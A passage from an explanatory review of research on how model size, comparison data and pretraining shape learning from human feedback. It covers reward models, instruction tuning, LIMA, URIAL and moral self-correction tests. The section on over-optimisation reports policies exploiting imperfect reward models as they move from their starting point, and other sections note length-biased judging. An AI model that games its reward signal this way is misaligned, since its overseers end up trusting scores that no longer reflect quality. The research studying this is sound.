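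No people labelled or judged text in these experiments. The researchers made the worse text in each pair by cutting a passage short, shuffling its sentences or replacing it with an unrelated one, and they calculated the win rates from the reward model's own scores. The three significant gains therefore show improvement only by the reward model's scoring, and whether people would prefer the results is still unknown. The work does show that PPO can run on very small models and that several failures came from software.

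### Feedback or help from a larger model

A small model may do well after preference training partly because of a larger one. The small model may have trained on the larger model's outputs or predictions, which is called distillation. The influence can also be less direct, as when people compare the larger model's outputs or when a larger reward model scores the small model's text.

Many small chat models made since 2023 were trained with both distillation and preference training, so their results are hard to use as evidence about the effect of feedback. Meta trained its 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models (2024) partly on the predictions of larger Llama models before preference training. If such a model outperforms GPT-2, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from people's preferences.

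Anthropic's experiments separate the effect of feedback from that of imitation better than most. Every policy had gone through context distillation before the feedback began, so the rise in Elo rating over the distilled model measures what the later training added. The small models therefore gained something beyond imitation. But that training still depended on comparisons of a much larger model's responses, so the experiments don't show that a small model could have improved if people had seen only responses from similar models. Both responses might then often have been poor, and the small model would have learned less from the comparisons.

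Each Pythia summariser was first given supervised fine-tuning on summaries written by Reddit users, then trained against a reward model of its own size. The reward models learned from comparisons of summaries by OpenAI's models, some smaller and some larger than the Pythia models. This worked well at 2.8 billion parameters, but at 1 billion it succeeded in only some runs. The successful 770-million-parameter summariser of 2023 had relied on a much larger network to rank its summaries. These results suggest that a model of about GPT-2's size benefits greatly from having a larger model judge its output.

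Haque and colleagues did not use a larger teacher model. They report that their trained 360-million-parameter model earned higher rewards than two publicly available chat models of similar size on stories and Wikipedia, but lower rewards than both on news. The reward model in this comparison appears to be the one their model was trained against, which would give their model an obvious advantage.

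### A jump or a slope

Whether the benefit of feedback appears suddenly as models grow depends partly on what researchers measure. Anthropic's Elo ratings show about the same gain at every size. Accuracy in predicting people's choices rises slowly with size in both Anthropic's helpfulness data and the Pythia experiments. The effect of feedback on test scores changes from a loss (an "alignment tax") to a gain as models grow, but this could happen through a steady rise. For example, if the effect were −3 points at one size and −1, +1 and +3 at the next three, it would change sign without any jump.

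On some individual tests, scores rose suddenly between one model size and the next. Bai and colleagues attribute this to listing the possible answers in the prompt for multiple-choice questions, which helped the large models and confused the small ones. They call the resulting curve arguably misleading.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made a more general argument of this kind in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They were writing about language models' abilities, not feedback, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time. At 97% per step it finishes 54% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time, so small improvements per step can raise the score a lot. When the researchers gave partial credit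 for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, apparent jumps in the GPT-3 models' scores became smooth curves.

Win rates against a fixed opponent can exaggerate a change in a similar way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that trails its opponent by 4 points of reward wins 2% of the time. If the model improves by 2 points at each step, its win rate rises to 12%, then 50%, 88% and 98%, with most of the change in the middle two steps. A summariser may therefore seem to improve suddenly as it overtakes human-written references, even if its quality is rising steadily. Elo ratings avoid the problem because they measure the underlying gap.

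One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program with one mistake may not run at all, so a user gets little from a model that is right 90% of the time at each step. For that user, usefulness does have a threshold, even though the underlying skill grew gradually. This may help explain why people began to find instruction-following models valuable when they did, but it doesn't show that anything abrupt happened inside the models or in how they responded to feedback.

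A stronger reply is that some jumps in performance remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. They found that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. If the ability to follow written instructions improves in the same way, feedback might produce broad instruction following only after pretraining has gone far enough. The experiments on feedback haven't tested this, because researchers have compared policies mainly by their number of parameters. The closest attempt is the perplexity rule of Haque and colleagues, which is based on fifteen runs without human judges.

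Failed training runs can also produce an apparent jump in benefit as model size increases, because a run that collapses gives no benefit however good the feedback was. The four Pythia runs at 1 billion parameters used the same data and settings, yet two collapsed. If fewer runs fail at larger sizes, the average benefit could rise quickly for that reason alone. Better engineering would then move the apparent threshold, as it did for the 70-million-parameter model that crashed on its first update until Haque and colleagues repaired the software.

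## Experiments on how many comparisons a reward model needs

Researchers can vary the number of comparisons as well as the size of the model. In 2019, about 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach GPT-2 a cheerful style, but 60,000 did not teach it to summarise well. Both are tiny amounts of data compared with the text used in pretraining, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how much the model could have learned from them.

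### How much information the choices carry

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information. Two such answers can identify one option in four, so a choice among four continuations carries at most 2 bits. 5,000 choices therefore carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, about the size of 200 words of plain text. GPT-2's pretraining text was 32 million times as large, though the ratio of information is smaller because text is repetitive.

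Real comparisons provide less than the maximum of one bit each because people disagree. In 2020, OpenAI's labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries. At that rate, a labeller's choice provides about 0.22 bits of information about which summary a researcher would choose. All 65,000 comparisons would provide about 14,000 bits, or less than 2 kilobytes.

Two kilobytes of choices are plenty for selecting among things a model already represents, though nobody could learn English from them. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities the choices can distinguish, so twenty bits are enough to pick one quality out of a million. If pretraining has given the network some internal measure of cheerfulness, a few hundred noisy choices could in principle identify it. The Atari agents could at least learn how a game works by playing it, whereas a language model that practises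 writing gets no outside information except the reward.

The calculation supports the pretrained-prior explanation, but it only gives a limit. It doesn't show how good the pretrained model has to be or how close real training comes to using every bit.

### How much data pretraining saves

Hernandez and his co-authors at OpenAI measured the saving for a different task, predicting Python code. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python from scratch and others on English text first. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. When Python was scarce, this amount followed a simple formula:

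D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is the amount of Python that pretraining was worth, D_F is the amount used for fine-tuning (both in characters), and N is the number of parameters. For English text followed by Python, k was about 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Dividing by D_F shows how many times over pretraining multiplies the data:

multiplier ≈ 19,000 · N^0.38 / D_F^0.82

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a multiplier of about 475, but the curves for that model show about 1,000, so the fit is only approximate. With either multiplier, the 300,000 characters had the same effect as well over 100 million.

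The multiplier from pretraining grows by a factor of 2.4 with ten times as many parameters and shrinks by a factor of 6.6 with ten times as much Python. By this rule, it would be about twice as large for a 6.7-billion-parameter model as for one of the size used in 2019, and about eight times as large for the full GPT-3. Both models are larger than any that Hernandez and colleagues tested, and their experiments measured how well models predict code, not how well they learn preferences. But in the formula, the multiplier grows steadily with model size, with no threshold.

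Given a fixed, small amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size, while pretrained models kept improving. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the fitted multiplier for the 40-million-parameter example rose to about 1,800. Pretraining helps more when the material is closely related to the task, which may be why features learned from photographs had barely improved the Atari reward models.

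The amount of pretraining matters for image models too. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that it had the largest effect on how well they did at new tasks, followed by model size. The amount of fine-tuning data had a comparatively small effect.

### Practice on votes from the web

Researchers can also train a reward model on other comparisons before training it on the ones they care about. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did this with about 8 million pairs of texts from the web. Most pairs were two StackExchange answers, one with more votes than the other. The rest came from Reddit comments and from Wikipedia edits that removed suspected vandalism.

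The team then fine-tuned the models on small datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, a test of common sense and five tests of ethical judgment. With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the practice clearly improved average accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters, but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

This looks more like a capability threshold than most of the results so far, and it occurs near the sizes of OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 summarisers. However, neither of those teams used this kind of practice, and five of the seven datasets were about ethics. The result suggests that small models have trouble transferring a sense of quality from one kind of text to another, but it doesn't show that they can't learn from the right kind of comparisons.

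Training on more text was not enough to produce the benefit. When Askell and colleagues trained models only to imitate the better text in each pair, the models did about as well as those that went straight to fine-tuning. Training only on the comparisons helped at first but hurt once there was more data for fine-tuning, perhaps because the models picked up trivial cues such as length. Training on imitation and comparisons at the same time worked best.

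The researchers also got better results by training the model to judge texts as good or bad, rather than teaching it the web voters' full ranking. If voters preferred text A to text B, the model learned to score "A is good" above "A is bad", and "B is bad" above "B is good", instead of scoring A above B. This raised accuracy by about 5 points with 500 pairs for fine-tuning and by 2 points with 5,000. The researchers think a detailed ranking hurts because the model has to unlearn parts of it when the new judges have different tastes.

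Askell and colleagues conclude that comparisons are most useful when quality is a matter of degree. On OpenAI's summaries, models trained on comparisons were much better at telling which summary people preferred than models trained only to imitate the preferred ones. On computer programs that either pass their tests or fail, the two methods did about equally well.

### Too few comparisons

Testing many combinations of model size and data with human labellers would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, used them to improve a 1.2-billion-parameter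 policy, and checked the results against the gold model's scores.

Reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more, all of them improved. The larger models generally improved faster, but they needed about as many comparisons as the smaller ones to start improving.

To find out whether the models had not trained for long enough, the team trained some of them on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. A reward model that always guesses has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss down to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655, so the models needed more distinct comparisons rather than more training.

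The figure of 2,000 is probably not a general minimum. Gao and colleagues note that their finding that larger models had no advantage contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of their setup. The simulated robots of 2017 learned from 700 human comparisons, and Anthropic's large reward models benefited from web votes when they had only 500 pairs to learn from. GPT-2's summaries used 60,000 comparisons, far more than any of these figures, so a shortage of comparisons is unlikely to explain why those summaries were poor.

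The size of the 2019 reward model is not an obvious explanation either. In Gao's experiments, a reward model with 12 million parameters could improve a policy a hundred times its size, and the 2019 reward model was more than sixty times larger than that reward model. Only two reward models, both with fewer than 3 million parameters, performed close to chance despite having plenty of data. But the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. Zhao and colleagues found that small ranking networks did not train reliably on OpenAI's human comparisons.

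### Too much optimisation

The same experiments showed how far a policy can safely follow an imperfect reward model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R, relative to the starting model's score, followed one formula when they sampled n responses and kept the best one:

R = d(α − βd)

It followed another when they used reinforcement learning:

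R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α controls the early improvement and β controls how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). The team chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so a small change in β can greatly change the peak's position and height. If α is 1, for example, reducing β from 1/3 to 1/4 moves the peak from a d of about 7 to about 20 and doubles the gold score there. In the experiments, α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the models got larger. A larger reward model therefore gave little extra benefit early in training, but it could be used for longer before the policy's responses got worse.

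These formulas also suggest why it helped to keep collecting comparisons during training. If a team covers the distance d in k equal rounds and fits a new reward model for each, the total becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the gain from the additional rounds. It is largest when the policy must move far from its starting point, as the Atari agents did, and when the reward model is easy to exploit. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which depends on α and β staying the same in every round and on the distances being additive.

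The experiments also produced no equally clear rule for the number of comparisons. More data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but α and β changed less regularly than they did with model size, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out. Because a model supplied the labels, the experiments could not capture cases where human labellers reward the wrong thing, as they did with copying in 2019.

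### Which judgments improve with size

More recent work suggests that how large a reward model needs to be depends on what it has to judge. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and Fudan University trained reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, then tested the models on three kinds of judgment.

All three models got steadily better at spotting deliberate flaws, such as inserted factual errors or answers that missed the question. On questions with a correct answer, including mathematics and programming, the smallest model did not improve on any test. The middle one improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on every test. This again looks like a threshold in model size, although three sizes are too few to show how sharp it is.

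More training on web votes did not, however, help models of any size predict people's overall preferences. The smallest model did clearly worse than the other two, but the 72-billion-parameter model seemed no better than the 7-billion one. This was partly because the models relied less on length and formatting as they learned more, while many of the judges still favoured long answers. After the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion model did better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests.

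The models had started out with the same bias toward longer answers. Early in training, they were right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer but only 57% when voters had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose. A reward model thus learns an easy cue like length first, and needs many more comparisons to learn when the cue is wrong. If labellers nearly always follow a shortcut, as they did with GPT-2's summaries, the data contain few exceptions to learn from.

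Training on the web votes first still helped reward models learn from other comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of reward models trained on 7,000 comparisons, with and without the StackExchange stage, and of models trained on a different set of 800,000 comparisons without it. The scores are corrected for style.

| Model size and test | 7,000 comparisons | Web votes, then 7,000 | 800,000 comparisons |
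|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, people's choices | 63.3% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 71.0% | 71.6% | 79.0% |
| 7 billion, code | 57.7% | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| 72 billion, people's choices | 64.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| 72 billion, mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
| 72 billion, code | 60.8% | 69.3% | 72.2% |

The web votes gave the largest model between half and three quarters of the improvement that the larger dataset did. The smaller model gained much less from them on mathematics and code, which fits Anthropic's finding that training on web votes helps large models more. But the two sets of comparisons cover different material, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of the number of comparisons.

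The source of the votes also affected accuracy. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly predicted people's choices between chatbot responses 62.8% of the time after training on StackExchange but only 55.1% after training on Reddit. Training on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 62.9%. A model that can learn general preferences from votes on mathematical answers must already represent much of what makes a response good, and training on the votes mainly teaches it to use that representation.

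Good data can also make up for a reward model's small size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and a dataset of 40 million comparisons, of which 26 million remained after filtering. People checked some of the labels, and language models guided by their judgments handled the rest. The developers report that the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best existing 70-billion-parameter reward model on average over seven benchmarks. This shows that a small model can judge well, but its judgment did not come from human feedback alone, since other language models had helped to choose its data.

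### Whether the judge or the learner has to be capable

With AI labellers, researchers can change the judge's ability while keeping the policy the same. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) replaced human labellers with three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model. On pairs of summaries where people had expressed a strong preference, the smallest model's labels matched people's preferences 62.7% of the time, the middle model's 73.8% and the largest model's 78.0%.

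These differences had a surprisingly small effect on the policy. Every policy and reward model in the experiment started from the smallest PaLM 2. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to the supervised model's 73% of the time when the comparisons came from people, 71% when they came from the largest PaLM 2, and 68% when they came from the smallest. The smallest labeller's agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, much like that of Anthropic's crowdworkers, but its comparisons could still train a policy of the same size.

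Part of the reason may be that the procedure removed some of the labeller's errors. Small models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also kept the labeller's probabilities, such as 60% for one summary and 40% for the other, which carry more information than a bare choice. Even the smallest labeller had already been instruction-tuned, so it could follow a written description of a good summary, whereas ordinary RLHF relies on people for that understanding.

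A stronger judge helps when the policy trains against it directly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy using judges that give their verdicts in words and range from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that answered immediately, the largest produced the best policy. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

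A formula fitted to 16 combinations of judge and policy gives the average effect of doubling each:

| Type of judge | Doubling the judge | Doubling the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 136 Elo points | 176 Elo points |
| Reasons first | 116 Elo points | 119 Elo points |

A lead of 136 rating points means a win rate of about 69%. Doubling the size of the policy raises the rating at least as much as doubling the size of the reward model, but part of that increase comes from larger policies usually being better before any feedback. Gao and colleagues separated this initial advantage from the gain due to feedback. They found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the same reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though it finished higher. Both began to over-optimise at about the same distance from their starting models.

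The judge can sometimes be the same model as the learner. In a second method, Lee and colleagues skipped the reward model and had the smallest PaLM 2 score each response from 1 to 10 while the policy trained. For helpful dialogue, the scorer and the starting policy were the same model, and people still preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's 66% of the time. The model could improve without a more capable judge because it could recognise better responses than the ones it usually wrote, provided it already wrote some of those better responses.

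## Experiments on what models can do from instructions and examples alone

Researchers can find out how often a pretrained model already writes good responses by describing the task in a prompt or fine-tuning the model on examples. Neither method requires collecting comparisons.

### A prompt instead of training

Askell and colleagues put a 4,600-word prompt in front of the user's text, without changing the model's parameters. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before the team had built any tests. The team tried it on the same seven sizes of model that Bai and colleagues later trained with feedback.

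The main test had about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. A model chose the answer a with the higher value of

log[P(a|q) / P(a)]

where q is the question. This measures how much more probable the question makes the answer, which avoids penalising an answer just for being long. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The prompt raised accuracy and made it improve faster with size. It helped on harmlessness too, although in none of the 14 conversations did the assistant refuse a harmful request.

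Size had a similar effect on toxic language. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text, according to an automatic detector. The prompt reduced toxicity. When the text to be continued was itself toxic, the reduction was greater in larger models, especially those with about 12 billion parameters or more.

Contractors also made about 6,000 comparisons between prompted models. The models' ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed up to 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attribute the plateau to the contractors, who had an incentive to finish quickly and may have missed differences between good models. The team excluded unprompted models because those models would rarely have kept to the form of a conversation, so the ratings don't measure how much the prompt helped.

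These results suggest that improvement is gradual, but on programming problems the prompt made the smaller models worse and the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models better. Bai and colleagues later found that feedback switched from lowering test scores to raising them in the same gap between model sizes. Since a prompt alone can produce this pattern, it probably reflects how well models of each size can use a description of an assistant, rather than anything special about feedback.

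Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits. A model that imitates an honest assistant may falsely imply that it can book a flight, because the assistants in its training data could. A prompt sets the kind of text the model continues but doesn't indicate which of its own continuations people would prefer.

### A threshold that moved

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many different tasks, each with a written instruction. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether this training teaches a model to follow instructions for tasks it hasn't practised. They took 62 existing datasets, sorted them into 12 groups such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on one group, they trained it on the others. Their 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, beat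 the full GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in the prompt.

The team then repeated the training on models of five sizes, using about 40 tasks. The training substantially improved performance on unfamiliar tasks for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the 40 tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

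Training on a variety of tasks was not enough without instructions. The large model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks when the team trained it on bare inputs and outputs, or replaced each instruction with the name of the dataset. Instruction tuning did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds almost nothing. FLAN beat its untuned base model on only three of seven such tasks.

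This was the clearest capability threshold anyone had reported for instruction following, but results published about a month later cast doubt on it. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) tuned a model called T0, with 11 billion parameters, on a similar mix of datasets. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which was about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task it hadn't been trained on. Tuning also improved a version with 3 billion parameters.

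The T0 team offers two reasons why its results conflict with FLAN's. The first is pretraining. T0 started from T5, which had learned to fill in words missing from a trillion tokens of text before a shorter period of ordinary next-token prediction. The second is that T0's instructions were more varied. FLAN's were usually a single short sentence, while T0's were written by 36 people who were encouraged to be creative. In one T0 prompt, the user says they run the website Quora and want to know whether two questions are similar enough to merge. Raising the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets. The team did not test the two reasons separately.

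In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the data by tuning the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on different collections of instructions. The table gives each tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. None of the collections included MMLU, and guessing would score 25%.

| Instruction collection | No examples in the prompt | With examples |
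|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| FLAN's original collection | 41.4% | 34.8% |
| The collection behind T0, expanded | 46.1% | 34.1% |
| Flan 2022 | 50.3% | 52.4% |

Better data raised the score by up to 15 points when prompts contained no examples and 21 when they did. The 2022 collection included more tasks, but several simple techniques also helped. The team mixed prompts with and without examples, balanced the sources, and reversed some tasks so that the model had to write the question for a given answer. Removing only the reversed tasks lowered the score by about 9 points on prompts without examples. The tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, though the two also differed in design and pretraining.

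Longpre and colleagues also tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,836 tasks. The models ranged from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). MMLU scores rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. The 250-million-parameter model kept improving well beyond FLAN's 40 tasks, so it seems unlikely that 40 tasks had used up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters.

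The threshold of 8 billion parameters or more was therefore specific to one training recipe. This supports the explanation based on better data and engineering, and shows that any claim that a model is "too small to follow instructions" must specify how the model was pretrained and tuned. But an exam with fixed answers tests only part of instruction following, and on customers' requests GPT-3 had improved less from training on the FLAN and T0 collections than from training on responses written by labellers.

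### Asking a model to avoid stereotypes

Anthropic found another apparent threshold with instructions that named a fairly abstract goal. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested eight models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all already trained with feedback to be helpful. They saved copies of each model at points between steps 50 and 1,000 of that training.

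In one test, models answered questions about text that didn't contain the answer. For example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model that relies on stereotypes picks the grandfather. With no further instruction, the largest models often gave the stereotyped answer. Adding a sentence that asked for an unbiased answer cut the bias score of the 175-billion-parameter model by about 43%. Asking it to reason about how to avoid bias before answering cut the score by about 84%.

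Ganguli and colleagues conclude that this ability appears at 22 billion parameters. But on this test, smaller models had bias scores near zero even without an instruction, so there was almost no bias for an instruction to reduce. Their second test gives better evidence of a threshold. Models filled in a pronoun in sentences such as one about a nurse whose shift is ending, and the researchers measured how closely the models' use of female pronouns correlated with the real share of women in each job. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. Asking models to avoid stereotypes lowered it only in those with at least 22 billion parameters.

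The effect of feedback also depended on the test. More feedback training reduced bias on the questions about stereotypes, most of all when the prompt asked for an unbiased answer. In a third test, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student. When told to ignore race, the largest model was 15 points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one after 50 steps of feedback training. After 600 steps the gap had closed, and after 1,000 the model favoured Black students by 10 points. More training therefore strengthened the instruction's effect but did not reliably bring the model closer to treating the students equally. In the pronoun test, training beyond the first 50 steps made no clear difference. The team tested no model without feedback training, so the study can't show whether the ability requires it.

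Later work disputes both the size threshold and the name "moral self-correction". *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that smaller models also have this ability. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) tests models' behaviour and analyses their internal activity, and concludes that they are not sensitive to moral differences and don't use outside feedback effectively when correcting themselves. If that is right, a model can comply with a request to be unbiased without being able to recognise bias reliably in its own answers.

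Still, only the larger models in the pronoun test responded to an instruction, whereas feedback raised the ratings of Anthropic's chat assistants by about the same amount at every size. Improving at familiar requests therefore seems to be different from acting on an unusual one, as the instruction-comprehension explanation predicts.

### A thousand examples, or three

If a base model already has the knowledge and skills it needs, a small number of examples should be enough to make it a usable assistant. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. The researchers picked 750 of these from sites such as StackExchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of instructions. The prompts were varied, but the responses were all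 in the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowdworkers compared the model, also called LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged its responses as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time. The figures were 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples that other researchers had generated automatically.

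In further experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on 16 times as many StackExchange examples did not improve the model's responses, as judged by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, and more varied prompts also helped.

LIMA was first trained without any multi-turn conversations. In ten test conversations, it failed on 15 of 42 turns. The team then added 30 sample conversations and trained the model again from the base model, after which it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations are far too few to teach a model to keep track of a discussion, so the base model must already have had most of that ability.

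Zhou and colleagues propose a strong version of the pretrained-prior explanation, which they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning teaches it which kind of format to use when interacting with people.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing a tuned model's responses with its base model's predictions. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which had been through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts, and checked how its base model ranked each token in the answers. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while words that carried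 the facts of an answer usually matched. The differences were concentrated near the start of a response.

The team then left the base models untuned and gave them a fixed prompt, called URIAL, containing general instructions and as few as three sample answers. Each answer begins by acknowledging the question, then lists the details and ends with a friendly summary. Lin and colleagues report that base models given this prompt matched or surpassed the tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b, the second of which had been trained with RLHF.

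### Whether tuning only selects

LIMA's results are weaker evidence against the value of feedback than they first appear. LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training on feedback. The researchers didn't train LLaMA on human comparisons to see whether it would beat LIMA. When Ouyang and colleagues made that kind of comparison with GPT-3, labellers clearly preferred the model trained with feedback. Counting ties in LIMA's favour also makes it look stronger against GPT-4. Its responses were rated "equal or better" 43% of the time, which means that people preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57%.

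Getting one good response from a model is also easier than making it a reliable assistant. Zhou and colleagues say that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak response from their model, LIMA. LIMA responded safely to six of ten prompts with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was only implied.

As with the Pythia summarisers, the counts of matching tokens are weaker evidence than they seem, because at each step the base model was given everything the tuned model had written so far. If the two models agreed 77.7% of the time at each step, and the steps were independent, the base model would reproduce ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. Actual agreement is lower at the start of a response and higher later, so the base model would often go wrong early if it wrote the response on its own.

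URIAL addresses part of this objection because the base model writes the whole response. But its designers modelled the style of their sample answers on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had learned from human feedback what people like. The prompt shows that a base model can adopt a good style from three examples, but not that anyone would have known which style to ask for without feedback.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which has no agreed measure. A change could be superficial because it takes few examples, because it alters few parameters or because a prompt can produce it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) treats all three as ways of finding a short program. Let C(p) be the length of the shortest program that reaches performance p on a task, and let C(p | M) be the length when the program can also use a pretrained model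 M. The hypothesis then becomes

C(p | M) ≪ C(p)

for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. A set of training examples, a small change to the parameters and a prompt each count as part of the program, so researchers can compare them in bytes.

The paper estimates these lengths for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, with three models. Programs of a few kilobytes could be enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. OpenAI's 65,000 summary comparisons contain a similar amount of information, just under 2 kilobytes by the earlier calculation. The match is rough because the tasks differ and ordinary training doesn't search for the shortest program.

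Results from saved copies of models at different stages of training show that strong performance was possible after pretraining alone, but often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the later stages of training, it took less than a kilobyte. It is fair to say that the ability was present before tuning, but "only selects" understates how hard the later training sometimes is. A few thousand comparisons couldn't carry megabytes of information, so where a base model needs that much, something else, such as supervised fine-tuning, has to supply most of it.

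### Surface cues or meaning

All this assumes that models respond to what an instruction means, and there was early evidence that they might not. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using more than 30 prompt templates. The models often learned just as fast from irrelevant or misleading templates as from ones that described the task properly. The words the models had to answer with, such as "yes" and "no", mattered more than the rest of the prompt.

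In those experiments, however, the models also trained on a few labelled examples, from which they could have learned the task regardless of the template's wording. An instruction matters most when there are no examples, and in that setting Webson and Pavlick found mixed results for instruction-tuned models. The T0 team, which included Webson, declined to take a position on why prompts work.

GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on how a request was worded, which gave good reason to doubt that it understood the request. The T0 team gave it a task with two possible answers, worded in ten ways that a fluent English speaker would understand. One wording gave 58.8% accuracy, while the other nine had a median of about 53%, barely better than guessing.

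The best evidence that models do respond to the content of instructions comes from the pronoun test of Ganguli and colleagues, because they gave the same model opposite requests. When they asked the 175-billion-parameter model to avoid stereotypes and reason first, the correlation between its pronouns and real employment figures fell to about 0, mostly because it switched to neutral pronouns. When they asked it to use female pronouns with a stated probability, such as 90% for nurses, the correlation rose to nearly 1. A model that reacted only to the topic, or to the presence of an instruction, would have behaved similarly in both cases. FLAN's worse performance when trained without instructions and InstructGPT's ability to carry out requests in French also support this conclusion.

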